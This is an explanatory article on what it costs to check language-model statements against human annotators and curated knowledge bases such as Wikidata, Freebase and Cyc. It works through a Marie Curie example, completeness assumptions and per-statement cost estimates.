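# The cost of human annotators and curated knowledge bases in checking the factuality of language models

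## What does it take to check a language model's statements?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of training text. This process doesn't compare the output with the world, so a fluent answer can be wrong, often only in part. Checking an answer's factuality means comparing each statement in it with a source outside the model. For years that meant looking the statement up in a knowledge base (a maintained collection of facts that its users treat as reliable) or paying people to find evidence and judge it. Both methods are slow and cost money, which is a large part of why researchers began building software to do the job.

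Checking a language model's statements takes a lot of work because one paragraph can contain dozens of them. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for short biographies and had people break the answers into single pieces of information. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 155 words and 35 such pieces. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would have been partly wrong.

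### Four claims about Marie Curie

Suppose a model, asked about the physicist Marie Curie, returns this invented answer:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes. In 1911 the French Academy of Sciences rejected her by a single vote.

The text about Marie Curie contains four claims, or statements that a reader can check separately: her birthplace, her birth year, her two prizes and the margin of the vote. All but the margin are easy to check. Any encyclopedia has her birthplace, and a structured knowledge base stores it as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). An entry in the Nobel nomination archive, *Nomination for Nobel Prize in Chemistry*, gives her year of birth (1867) and lists the physics prize of 1903 and the chemistry prize of 1911.

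That entry has no field for the Academy's vote, so a checker has to read prose accounts, and these disagree. *Marie Curie*, by the organisation Women's Voices Now, says Curie lost "by a single vote", 28 to 27. The margin is two votes in Scientific American's *100 Years Ago* (1911), a news report from that year, and in *Scandal and Recovery (1910 -1913)*, a history page of the American Institute of Physics. A checker who read only one of these pages would judge the model right or wrong depending on the page.

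*Marie on the Threshold* (Piskurewicz, 2011), a historian's account, mostly resolves this. It reports that 58 members took part and voted twice. On the first ballot, the physicist Édouard Branly got 29 votes, Curie 28 and Marcel Brillouin one. Branly's 29 votes were exactly half, which is presumably why there was a second ballot, which he won by 30 to 28. Curie was therefore one vote behind on the first ballot, which elected nobody, and lost the deciding ballot by two. A count of 28 to 27 matches neither ballot. The model's claim is best read as wrong, though it could be defended. Even the day is uncertain, since Piskurewicz gives 24 January and the other two accounts that include a day give the 23rd.

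### The four steps of a check

A person or program checking a response has to split it into claims, find evidence for each, compare the claim with the evidence, and give a verdict.

Splitting a text into checkable claims takes judgment. "Born in Warsaw in 1867" has to become two claims, each naming Curie, because nobody can check a claim without knowing who it is about. Many sentences yield no claim at all. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only statements about a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it in the real world, and leaves out advice, fiction and opinion. This method found 2.08 checkable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories. It was a response to earlier software that extracted everything. One such program, SAFE, turned a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first that it is a place and the last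 that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

There is often no single correct way to split a sentence into claims, either. The last sentence of the Curie biography could count as one claim or as two (that the Academy rejected her in 1911 and that the margin was one vote). When Min and colleagues gave human annotators a machine-generated list of facts to revise, the annotators split the proposed facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

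The next step is finding evidence, which doesn't always settle a claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese test set of 1,913 claims from model answers and gave annotators up to ten candidate web pages per claim, all from a list of 1,397 approved domains. They excluded two fact-checking sites because an article there might already contain the verdict. Only two claims had no candidate page, but 29% of the claims ended up undecided, almost always because the annotators could not settle them from the pages they had.

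Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it and contradicts none. A page confirming that the Academy turned Curie down in 1911 therefore doesn't support the sentence about a single vote. Sometimes a checker has to establish that the sources don't mention something, which takes longer. For example, one system tested by Min and colleagues generated the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). To mark that as unsupported, a checker has to read her Wikipedia page and the film's page and notice that neither mentions the other.

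The verdict is usually supported, refuted or undecided. Song and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undecided claim. In the first, the evidence leaves some part of the claim open. In the second, some sources support a part of the claim that others contradict, as with the Curie vote before the historian's account is found. In their human study, only 7 of 320 claims had conflicting evidence, while 128 lacked decisive evidence. Some evaluations use only two labels. Min and colleagues label both contradicted facts and facts that Wikipedia omits as "Not-supported", so readers can't tell from the score alone how many of a model's unsupported statements are false.

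A verdict also needs a date, because some facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive, change over time. Niwa and colleagues count 46% of their questions as having answers that could change, so they attach a reference date to each label.

### Truth and faithfulness

A statement can be called "factual" because it is true, meaning that it agrees with the world, or because it is faithful, meaning that it agrees with a particular supplied document, such as a report the model has to summarise.

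A summary can be faithful to its source without being true, and vice versa. If a model summarizes the Women's Voices Now page by saying "she lost by a single vote," the summary is faithful to the page but false for the ballot that decided the seat. A summary that corrected the margin to two votes would be true but unfaithful. Faithfulness is also cheaper to check, because the evidence is already provided and nobody has to search for it or argue about whether it is reliable.

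In practice, checking whether a statement is true also means comparing it with documents, and someone has to choose them. Min and colleagues ask whether a source that the reader trusts supports a fact, not whether the fact is true everywhere and for everyone. That seems the right choice for a measurement, but a source can omit true facts. They took 30 statements by ChatGPT about little-known people, all unsupported by Wikipedia, and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which is on Google Books but was missing from Wikipedia. The sample is small, so the 10% is rough, but a low score against one source clearly combines the model's errors with the source's gaps.

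### Factual precision

The usual summary of such a check is factual precision, the share of a response's facts that the chosen source supports. The unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence carrying a single piece of information:

f(y) = (number of supported atomic facts) / (number of atomic facts)

In the notation of Min and colleagues, y is the response, A_y the list of its atomic facts and C the source. Each fact a in the list scores 1 if C supports it and 0 if not, and f(y) is the mean of those scores:

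f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every a in A_y

A model's overall score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered.

The Curie biography scores 3/4, or 0.75, if the margin counts as wrong. If its last sentence is split into two claims, the rejection and the margin, the same text scores 4/5, or 0.80. Scores are comparable only if the same procedure split the texts. They also measure only precision and ignore coverage. An answer that gave only Curie's birthplace would score a perfect 1, and the average excludes refusals. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts per response alongside the score.

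The formula rests on three assumptions, and each of them fails somewhere.

*Support is undebatable.* Two careful readers should agree on whether the source supports a fact. In the biography study, about 70% of annotators' disagreements concerned facts that were open to argument, such as whether Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article includes the word "inventor", but according to the text, Alexander Graham Bell invented a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because such cases are uncommon there, and they advise against using the score where facts are nuanced or contested.

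The assumption that *all facts weigh the same* is the hardest of the three to defend. Only a quarter of the claims collected by Niwa and colleagues directly answered the user's question; 65% were supplementary and the rest were irrelevant. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and the response began by saying that there is normally a fee, which is false. If the response also contained nine correct supplementary claims, it would score 0.9 even though it gave the user the wrong answer.

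*The source does not contradict itself.* Wikipedia mostly meets this condition, though its pages disagreed on whether the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009. The open web falls far short of it, as the Curie vote shows. Searching the web instead of Wikipedia fills many of the gaps in coverage but introduces more of these conflicts.

### Why checkers turned to knowledge bases and people

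Researchers in translation and summarisation had long used a cheaper way to score text. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. An open-ended request has no such reference, because many different biographies of Curie could all be accurate. Even with a reference, overlap is a poor guide to truth. If the reference is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", a false version with "Paris" in place of "Warsaw" still matches seven of the eight words, while "the physicist came from what is now the Polish capital" is correct but shares no words with it.

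The other shortcut is to ask a language model whether the claim is true, but a model judging from memory may share the misconception that produced the error. Min and colleagues give the example of Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect. Asked without evidence, a model accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, which they attribute to an association between his name and that nationality. Comparing the claim with several answers sampled from the model under test and taking a majority vote gave the same wrong result. One version was wrong even after retrieving Wikipedia passages, so evidence helps only if the judge uses it. Evidence does generally help, though. Niwa and colleagues tested six models, and all of them judged claims better with the deciding passage than from memory.

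The remaining option is to check the claims against sources outside the model, which takes a person or a program able to read them. A knowledge base suits claims like the birthplace and the birth year, because each answer is stored in a field and looking it up takes almost no time. People can check the claim about the vote, since they can notice that two accounts describe different ballots, look for a third account, and decide what the model's sentence most plausibly meant.

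### What a check costs

The cost of a check by people comes down to one identity:

cost = claims × checks per claim × minutes per check × hourly rate / 60 + cost of the source

"Checks per claim" is the number of people who judge each claim independently. In the study by Niwa and colleagues, three annotators each judged 1,952 claims (the total before duplicates and unreadable items were removed), at about three minutes a judgment. The labour term therefore gives 17,568 minutes, or 293 hours, close to the recorded total of 294. For the Curie biography, two annotators at the same pace would need a combined 24 minutes to check four claims. At $20 an hour, within the range that Min and colleagues paid their freelancers, checking the two sentences would cost $8.

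Because the terms multiply, adding a second annotator doubles the labour cost. Splitting each claim into two also doubles it, unless the smaller claims are quicker to check. Minutes per check is the least stable term. It averages claims like the birth year, which take seconds to check, with claims like the vote, which can take several pages of reading and some thought about French election procedure. A batch with many obscure claims will therefore cost more than an estimate based on the average.

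The identity leaves out the labour of splitting the responses, recruiting and training the annotators, and settling their disagreements, unless the hourly rate is set high enough to cover it. Min and colleagues gave every worker a two-hour qualification test, which is longer than many small checking jobs would take.

Unlike the other costs, the cost of the source does not grow with each claim. Using Wikipedia costs an evaluator almost nothing because volunteers write it and donors fund it, but if the evaluator has to build a knowledge base and keep it current, that work can make up most of the total cost.

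## How does a knowledge base check a claim, and which claims does it miss?

The hard part of a look-up in a structured knowledge base is turning a sentence into the right query. Several recent studies use Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit and anyone can query. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had about 118 million entries in August 2025, and *FactNet* (2026) reports more than a billion statements. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (Heist, Hertling and colleagues, 2020) describes alternatives including DBpedia, whose software turns the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles into triples, and Freebase, a volunteer project that Google bought in 2010 and later closed.

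### One claim, step by step

To check the claim "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the software first has to recognise that "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw" name things that might have entries. That is easy here but harder in the second sentence of the invented biography, where Curie appears only as "her". A mistake at this step can attach a fact to the wrong person. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014), which describes a knowledge base that Google extracted from the web, gives the example of software that confuses Barack Obama with his father and concludes that the president was born in Kenya.

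The next step is entity linking, which matches each name to a single entry. The system in *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) tries an exact keyword search and, if that finds nothing, picks the entry closest in meaning, as measured by a language model's numerical representation of the words. Linking can fail when several things share a name. When Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, searched Wikidata for "Hamlet", they got the 1948 film instead of the play, so their software could not confirm that Shakespeare wrote the play. A fallback for failed searches wouldn't have helped, because the search returned an entry with the right name.

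The software must also map the wording to one of the knowledge base's relations. "Born in" means place of birth before "Warsaw" and date of birth before "1867". Each knowledge base also has its own conventions. According to the University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), Wikidata has a class for actors, but its editors hardly use it and record acting as a profession instead. A program that searches the class will therefore miss most actors. The knowledge base may have no relation for the margin of the Academy's vote.

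The next step is to query the knowledge base, usually in SPARQL, a language for searching collections of triples. Asking for every recorded birthplace of Marie Curie is better than asking whether the triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) exists, because a "no" to the second question could mean either that the entry has a different birthplace or that it has none. If the fact can change, the query must also include the date, or it may return Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, for a claim about who ran the company in a later year.

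Finally, the software compares the result with the claim. If the entry has Warsaw, the claim is supported. If the model had written "Paris", a checker would normally refute the claim, and the instructions in *DARE* (2026), a recent checker built on a language model, include this rule. But two different values don't always conflict. Obama was born in Honolulu and also in Hawaii, so Dong and colleagues had to add geographical knowledge for their system to accept both. In *DARE*, the checker's language model is also instructed to fall back on its own knowledge when the retrieved facts are irrelevant. This leaves fewer claims undecided, but some of the verdicts then rest on that model's memory, which the look-up was supposed to replace.

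### When the triple is missing

If all of this works and the query still returns nothing, the claim may be false, or nobody may have entered the fact. Most large knowledge bases therefore use the open-world assumption, which means that an absent statement may be true or false. The closed-world assumption treats every absent statement as false, which suits a company's list of employees but not a general encyclopedia.

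Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use a small sample entry for Marie Curie to explain this. The entry has her birthplace, her birth year and her Polish citizenship, but not her Russian or French citizenship. Under awards, it lists the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal and leaves out the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They measure such gaps by recall, the share of the true statements that the knowledge base holds:

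recall = |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|

K is the knowledge base, and Kⁱ is an ideal one that contains every true statement in its domain. For a selection σ, such as "all citizenships of Marie Curie", recall is the fraction of matching statements in Kⁱ that K also contains. The sample entry lists one of her three citizenships, so its recall for that selection is 1/3. The list is complete only when recall equals 1.

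A checker seldom knows how many facts a complete knowledge base would contain, so it is hard to tell how much is missing. For some relations, common sense is enough to show that the gaps are enormous, even among the basic biographical facts that a knowledge base should cover best. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) reports that in 2016 Wikidata recorded a father for only 2% of the people in it. Dong and colleagues report that in October 2013, 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth and 75% had no recorded nationality.

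Claims about a relation with only one value are much easier to check. Curie has one birth year, so an entry with 1867 refutes every other year, provided that the entry is correct and belongs to the right person. A person can have several citizenships, prizes or children, so a new value conflicts with the list only if the list is complete. Sometimes an outside count can be used to test completeness. Razniewski and colleagues note that if a reliable text gives the number of physics laureates as 218 and the knowledge base has 218, any further candidate should be rejected. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* reports that software could also predict which lists were complete, with up to 100% precision for some relations.

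### The local closed-world assumption

Dong and colleagues needed millions of true and false triples to train and test their software, and couldn't have people label them all. Their compromise was the local closed-world assumption. Let O(s, p) be the set of values that Freebase holds for a subject s and a relation p. For a candidate triple (s, p, o):

- if o is in O(s, p), label the triple correct;
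- if O(s, p) has values but o is not among them, label it incorrect;
- if O(s, p) is empty, give no label and discard the triple.

In effect, the rule treats a list as complete as soon as it has one item. Applied to the sample entry for Curie, the three assumptions give these verdicts:

| Claim about Curie | In reality | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | true | supported | supported | supported |
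| Born in Paris | false | refuted | undecided | refuted |
| Citizen of Australia | false | refuted | undecided | refuted |
| Citizen of France | true | refuted | undecided | refuted |
| Won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | true | refuted | undecided | refuted |
| Died in 1934 | true | refuted | undecided | undecided |

The local rule works for the birthplace and avoids a mistake about the year of death, which the entry lacks. But it wrongly marks her French citizenship and her second Nobel Prize as false because the entry lists another citizenship and other awards. Freebase also often listed about five actors for a film when most films have a cast of 10 to 20, so the rule would label most of the true cast members as incorrect.

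To find out how much this mattered, Dong and colleagues had raters research a sample of the triples, and dropped 305 that they could not decide. They then scored their system by how often it ranked a random true triple above a random false one. The score was 0.959 with labels from the local rule and 0.869 with labels from people. They took the modest drop as indirect support for the rule. Their reasoning seems fair for training software on a very large scale, where some wrong labels are tolerable. It is a weaker defence of using the rule to check a single response, because the errors fall systematically on true statements that nobody has entered.

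A checker can also answer "insufficient evidence" instead of guessing. The one described in *R2-KG* (2025) must then name the relation it would need. This answer is correct when the triple is missing from the knowledge base, but someone still has to find the evidence elsewhere.

### Testing models on facts that a knowledge base holds

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019), the first well-known use of knowledge bases to test language models, avoided most of these difficulties by starting from stored facts instead of the model's text. Its test, LAMA, uses a template to turn a triple such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) into a sentence with a blank, "Marie Curie was born in ____". The model ranks every word in a fixed vocabulary as a candidate for the blank, and the higher it ranks "Warsaw", the better its score. Because the test covers only facts already in the source,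 it doesn't have to link names or deal with missing triples.

The fill-in-the-blank format also had limits. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) observes that most tests of this type could use only answers that a model stores as a single unit of text, which excludes many names. A clumsy template can also understate a model's knowledge. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ____ by profession", which might get a worse answer than "Obama worked as a ____". For this reason, *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a LAMA score as only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. Some blanks also have several right answers. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that birds have legs, but they also have eyes.

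KGHaluBench, a test by Robertson and colleagues, also starts from stored facts but lets the model write freely. The software picks a random Wikidata entry and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. It first compares the answer with a Wikipedia description to check whether the model is describing the right thing. Then it turns each fact's Wikidata triple into a sentence and uses language models to judge whether the answer states it. Each of 25 models answered 1,500 questions, in ten runs of 150.

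GPT-5 did best, scoring 65.6% on a measure of accuracy adjusted for question difficulty. About 40% of the stronger models' answers had exactly one of the three facts wrong, but this counts omitted facts as well as false ones. The verdicts agreed with human judgment 79% of the time on whether an answer was about the right subject and 88% on single facts.

Coverage is the larger limit. KGHaluBench discards any entry with fewer than three usable facts and draws another, so it never asks about those entries. It also leaves most of each answer unchecked. At the density that Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies, a 200-word answer would contain about 45 atomic facts, and KGHaluBench checks three of them.

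### Checking what a model wrote

Garrido-Merchán and Puente started from the model's output, which is the harder approach. They had GPT-4.1 write short, machine-readable statements about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. From these they took 76 facts covering six relations, such as who wrote a work or where something is located. They then used Wikidata's search function to match the names to its entries and ran SPARQL queries.

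Wikidata confirmed 36 of the 76 facts, or 47%. It had no match for 13, and one used a relation that the software didn't support. The remaining 26 appeared to contradict Wikidata, but the researchers checked them by hand and found that 24 were correct facts linked to the wrong entry.

After this correction, they report an accuracy of 96.8%, or 60 of 62 facts. That figure excludes 14 facts that the check could not decide. If those are included, the software and the researchers together confirmed 60 of 76 facts, or 79%. The model was probably more accurate than either number suggests, since a separate manual check of 250 statements on other topics found one error.

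The results varied greatly by relation. The check confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years, 9 of 18 claims about authorship and none of 9 claims about who influenced whom, which the researchers attributed to gaps in Wikidata. These figures are approximate because the breakdown adds up to 39 confirmed facts out of 67, while the reported total is 36 out of 76. The sample is also small and covers some of the most famous subjects. Linking might be easier or harder for obscure subjects, but their entries would almost certainly contain less information.

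### What look-ups do well

A knowledge base is still useful for checking claims like Curie's birth year. Software graded all 37,500 answers in KGHaluBench; a person taking three minutes over each would have needed 1,875 hours. Another team can also repeat the look-up, because the same query on the same dated copy of Wikidata returns the same result, whereas two people searching the web may find different pages.

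A reader can also trace a verdict to an entry, and Wikidata's editors can attach a reference to each statement. But the entry doesn't contain the passage that proves the fact. *FactNet* tries to fill this gap by linking Wikidata statements to evidence in Wikimedia's pages.

Since a triple doesn't depend on wording, one entry can serve many languages. *SWORD* (2026) turns Wikidata triples into sentences in several languages and has models judge whether they are true. All these advantages depend on people or software having filled in the entry and kept it current.

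### Wikipedia, and the choice of biographies

Wikipedia is also a curated source, but it is written in prose. An article can explain a two-ballot election, which a triple can't. The checker no longer has to find a matching relation, but someone has to read the article.

A knowledge base can still miss true claims because it leaves out many facts. One system tested by Min and colleagues generated the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, and the annotators marked it as unsupported because his Wikipedia page mentions no donations. This is close to applying a local closed-world assumption to the article. The assumption is reasonable for a major film role, which a good article would mention, but much less reasonable for gifts to charity. A fact can also be on a different Wikipedia page from the one checked. The article on the newspaper *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore as a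 member of its staff, but the article on Arbore doesn't mention the paper, and an annotator wrongly marked the claim as unsupported.

Biographies suited Min and colleagues because they leave little room for debate, they contain specific claims about people of many nationalities and professions, and Wikipedia covers people reasonably well. Biographical facts were already a standard test. *KILM* (2023) notes that one of LAMA's four sources concentrates on dates and places of birth. Biographies were a sensible place to start, but they made Wikipedia look more complete than it would for most requests.

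Knowledge bases only partly cover rare subjects. The biography study sampled only people with a Wikipedia page, 183 in all, and even among them ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the most common names to 16% for the rarest. Short articles probably account for some of that fall, but the web search described earlier found support for few of the claims missing from Wikipedia, so most of the errors seem real. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a knowledge base of 38 million triples drawn from a language model. Web searches could verify the large majority of its entities that Wikidata lacked, which gives an idea of how much a curated knowledge base can leave out.

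Coverage drops quickly outside biographies. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) reports that only 35.9% of the entities in one set of summaries matched a Wikidata entry. With Wikipedia as the source, the share was 55.2% for that set and 45% for another. The researchers had GPT-4o write the missing background entries and found 94% of a sample of 50 accurate. This solves the coverage problem, but it tests language models against entries that a language model wrote, so it is hard to recommend for anything but a rough score.

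Knowledge bases can also miss claims about recent events. Edits to Wikidata appear at once, but somebody has to make them. Releases were months apart for DBpedia and years apart for YAGO, another knowledge base built from Wikipedia, according to University of Mannheim slides that draw on a 2017 comparison. Events of any date were also scarce. In the figures from Heist and colleagues, Wikidata had about 5.3 million people and 580,000 events, while about 35 million of its 52 million entries were works such as books and films, mainly because of imported library catalogues.

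These tests include almost no causal claims. Garrido-Merchán and Puente's software can record that one thing causes another, but none of the six relations they checked against Wikidata is causal. If a model wrote that Curie lost the Academy's vote because she was a woman, a checker would need historians' accounts and a way to weigh them.

Qualified claims are also hard to check. Wikidata can attach dates and other details to a statement, but a phrase such as "many people believe" changes what the sentence asserts. Razniewski and colleagues note the common misconception that Curie discovered uranium. A model that wrote "many people wrongly believe that Curie discovered uranium" would be right, but a program that reduced the sentence to the triple (Marie Curie, discovered, uranium) would mark it as false.

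## What does a curated knowledge base cost to build and keep current?

A look-up takes almost no time because someone has already written the entry. Few projects publish what that work cost. Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, made the first attempt to estimate it, for five knowledge bases. He found that one statement costs between $2 and $6 to write by hand and roughly 1 to 15 cents to extract with software. Two of the printed figures don't follow from their inputs, and some of the assumptions are generous. Wright (2018), in *Great Innovative Idea*, reports Paulheim's comment that other assumptions could give other results at every step, and his hope that readers would question the ones he made.

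### Cyc: paying experts

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that software can use. Only a dedicated group of experts edits it. According to lecture slides from the University of Mannheim, the original plan called for 350 person-years and 250,000 rules. By June 2017, the project had taken about 1,000 person-years and $120 million, and it had 21 million axioms and rules, 84 times as many as planned.

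Paulheim gets his estimate of $5.71 per assertion by dividing $120 million by 21 million assertions. It is the firmest of his estimates because it starts from a reported total. His time estimate of 9.5 minutes per assertion is wrong, because 1,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each come to 2 million hours, or 5.7 minutes per assertion. To reach 9.5 minutes, everyone on the project would have had to work about 64 hours a week all year.

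The money also bought little that would help check a biography. *Linked Data Quality of DBpedia, Freebase, OpenCyc, Wikidata, and YAGO* (Färber et al.) found no values for people's dates and places of birth and death in OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, so nobody could have used it to confirm that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. The commercial version may have had more.

### Freebase: a price for work that people mostly didn't do

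The total cost of Freebase is not known, so Paulheim estimated the cost per statement. He assumed that adding a statement takes as long as writing a sentence in Wikipedia, which gave $2.25 per statement. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that pays for almost 19 minutes of work.

The analogy probably overstates the cost of each triple. A sentence usually contains several facts. At the density that Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies, a 20-word sentence has four or five, which would cost about 50 cents each. Freebase also spread single facts over several triples. Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues (2016) note in *From Freebase to Wikidata* that it needed more than six triples to record that Barack Obama had been president since 20 January 2009, which would cost over $13 at $2.25 each. Freebase also stored birthplaces twice, under the person and under the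 place.

A bigger problem is that Freebase grew mainly through bulk imports, not manual entry, according to Färber et al. One source was MusicBrainz, a database of recorded music. About 77% of Freebase's entities were in the media domain and 42% of those were release tracks, so nearly a third of its entities were tracks on records. Someone had entered those tracks in MusicBrainz, but copying them into Freebase took far less than 19 minutes per fact.

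The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as a statement. In *freebase-triples*, Chah (2017) found that nearly 60% of the final copy of the data was redundant. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues removed names, identifiers, descriptions and similar material, which left 442 million "useful" facts. They also had a reviewed set of 1.6 million human-curated facts.

| What counts as a statement | Number | Total at $2.25 each |
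|---|---|---|
| Every triple | 3 billion | $6.75 billion |
| Triples left after Chah's cuts | 1.3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| "Useful" facts | 442 million | $1 billion |
| Facts in the reviewed set | 1.6 million | $3.6 million |

The figure in the last row is too low an estimate of the manual work, since volunteers also entered facts that never reached the reviewed set. But $6.75 billion is not believable, and the range is too wide to give a useful total. Although $2.25 may be a fair guess at the cost of having one person research and enter one fact, it shouldn't be multiplied by 3 billion.

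### DBpedia, YAGO and NELL: cheap software and free labour

For the other three knowledge bases, Paulheim divided the estimated cost of developing the software by the number of statements. NELL, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, is at the expensive end, at about 15 cents per statement. It extracts facts from ordinary web pages, while DBpedia and YAGO rely mainly on Wikipedia. Once the software exists, running it on more pages costs little, which is why automatically created collections are typically larger, according to Färber and Rettinger (2018) in *Which Knowledge Graph Is Best for Me?*.

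The other slip is in the DBpedia figure. Dividing the $5.1 million development cost by 400 million statements gives about 1.3 cents per statement, but the figure in the paper is 1.85 cents. That would require a total of $7.4 million, so the printed total may leave out a component. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with $2.25.

The estimate of DBpedia's cost leaves out the work of the Wikipedia volunteers who had already collected the facts. Volunteers had spent an estimated 41 million hours editing the English Wikipedia by April 2012. This figure is based on the timing of their edits, so it misses work such as an afternoon of library research that led to a single edit. At the minimum wage, 41 million hours would cost $297 million. Adding that to DBpedia's cost raises it from 1.3 cents to 76 cents a statement. This is surely too much, because most of the hours went into prose that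 DBpedia doesn't use. But even a tenth of the labour would raise the cost to almost 9 cents a statement.

### Do expensive statements contain fewer errors?

Paulheim also compared the cost per statement with the error rate. The more expensive knowledge bases tended to have fewer errors. The exception was NELL, which had more errors than expected for its cost.

The trend is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of the error rates come from Färber et al., who took 100 people from each knowledge base and compared their dates and places of birth and death, up to 400 facts in all, with an authority file that German libraries maintain by hand. They found three errors in DBpedia, three in YAGO and four in Wikidata, including a date of death that was off by a day. With three errors in 400, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%, so the sample is too small to rank these sources.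 OpenCyc got a perfect score because it had no values to test. Färber et al. warn that only a very large sample might show meaningful differences. The library file often couldn't be used to check the facts, since many of the people had no entry in it or only a sparse one.

NELL's position in the comparison of cost with quality is easier to believe. NELL probably ranks there because it processes whatever is on the web, whereas Wikipedia's editors have already removed many errors before DBpedia or YAGO processes a page. If so, the accuracy of the cheap knowledge bases depends partly on volunteers' work, and the comparison is wrong to leave that work out of their costs.

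### Upkeep

These prices all cover only building, and exclude the cost of keeping the statements true afterwards, which grows with the size of the collection.

In August 2015, Wikidata had 66 million statements and about 6,000 active contributors, or 11,000 statements per contributor. By early 2025 it had about 1.65 billion statements, and would have needed 150,000 active contributors to keep the same ratio. Spending ten seconds a year on each statement would take 4.6 million hours, the work of about 2,300 full-time staff. That is slightly less than the 5.1 million hours a year that volunteers were putting into the whole English Wikipedia in early 2012. In practice, maintainers need to check statements that can change and find those that someone has vandalised, but they don't need to recheck fixed facts such as Marie Curie's birth year annually.

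The closure of Freebase showed how scarce this attention is. Google offered the data to Wikidata in 2014, but Wikidata's editors decided that its quality was too low for a direct import. Freebase had, for example, classed the city of Boston as a person. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues also feared that adding so much data at once would overwhelm the editors who would have to maintain it. They built a tool that showed volunteers one Freebase statement at a time, to approve or reject with a click. By January 2016 they had loaded more than 14 million statements into it. Just over a hundred people had used it and made about 90,000 decisions, enough to cover less than 1% of the statements even at one decision each.

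The evidence behind a knowledge base's entries also has to be maintained. Freebase rarely recorded where a fact came from, so Pellissier Tanon and colleagues took supporting web pages from Google's Knowledge Vault. The pages usually stated the fact, and the fact was usually right, but many were social network pages or shopping reviews, which Wikidata doesn't accept as references. The version of Wikidata that Färber et al. examined had 971,000 stored references for 74 million statements, or 1.3%. Not every statement needs a reference, but a checker looking for the evidence behind an entry would often have found none.

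Automatic extraction avoids much of this work. DBpedia's developers have moved to monthly releases, with more than 21 billion triples and little effort per release, because they only have to keep the software working. If a footballer changes clubs, a Wikipedia editor updates the fact box and the next release includes the change.

### How a stale entry makes a correct answer look wrong

A knowledge base goes out of date when its upkeep stops. Freebase stopped accepting edits on 31 March 2015, and the site closed in May 2016. The last copy is still available for download, and Google's *Data Dumps* describes it as outdated and unmaintained.

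In that copy, Obama's presidency has a start date and no end date, which was correct in March 2015. Suppose an evaluator uses it in 2026 to check a model's answer that Donald Trump is the US president. The look-up returns Obama as the current holder of the office. Since a country has one president at a time, the software wrongly marks the claim as refuted, even though every step worked as intended. If a model that had learned nothing since 2015 answered "Obama", the software would mark that answer as "supported".

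An outdated copy of a knowledge base can reverse the ranking of two models. If a response makes 20 true claims, two of which concern facts that have changed since the copy was made, it scores 18/20, or 0.90. An older model that makes the same claims but gives the outdated version of those two facts scores 1.00. Newer models lose more because their answers reflect more of the changes.

Relations that can have several values cause less serious errors. A prize that someone won in 2020 is missing from an older copy, and a careful checker leaves the claim undecided. The software could avoid the false verdict about the president in the same way, by comparing the date of the claim with the date of the copy and leaving any later claim undecided, but the evaluator would still have to find the answer somewhere else. Comparing dates also doesn't help with entries that were already out of date when the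 copy was made, because the copy's date doesn't show when anyone last checked a particular entry.

### A high fixed cost and a nearly free look-up

With a knowledge base, nearly all the money goes out before the first check:

cost per settled claim = (building cost + yearly upkeep × years) / number of claims settled + cost of one look-up

The last term is a fraction of a cent for a simple query, so the result depends almost entirely on how many claims the knowledge base settles. Claims outside its coverage don't count toward that number, since someone has to check them another way.

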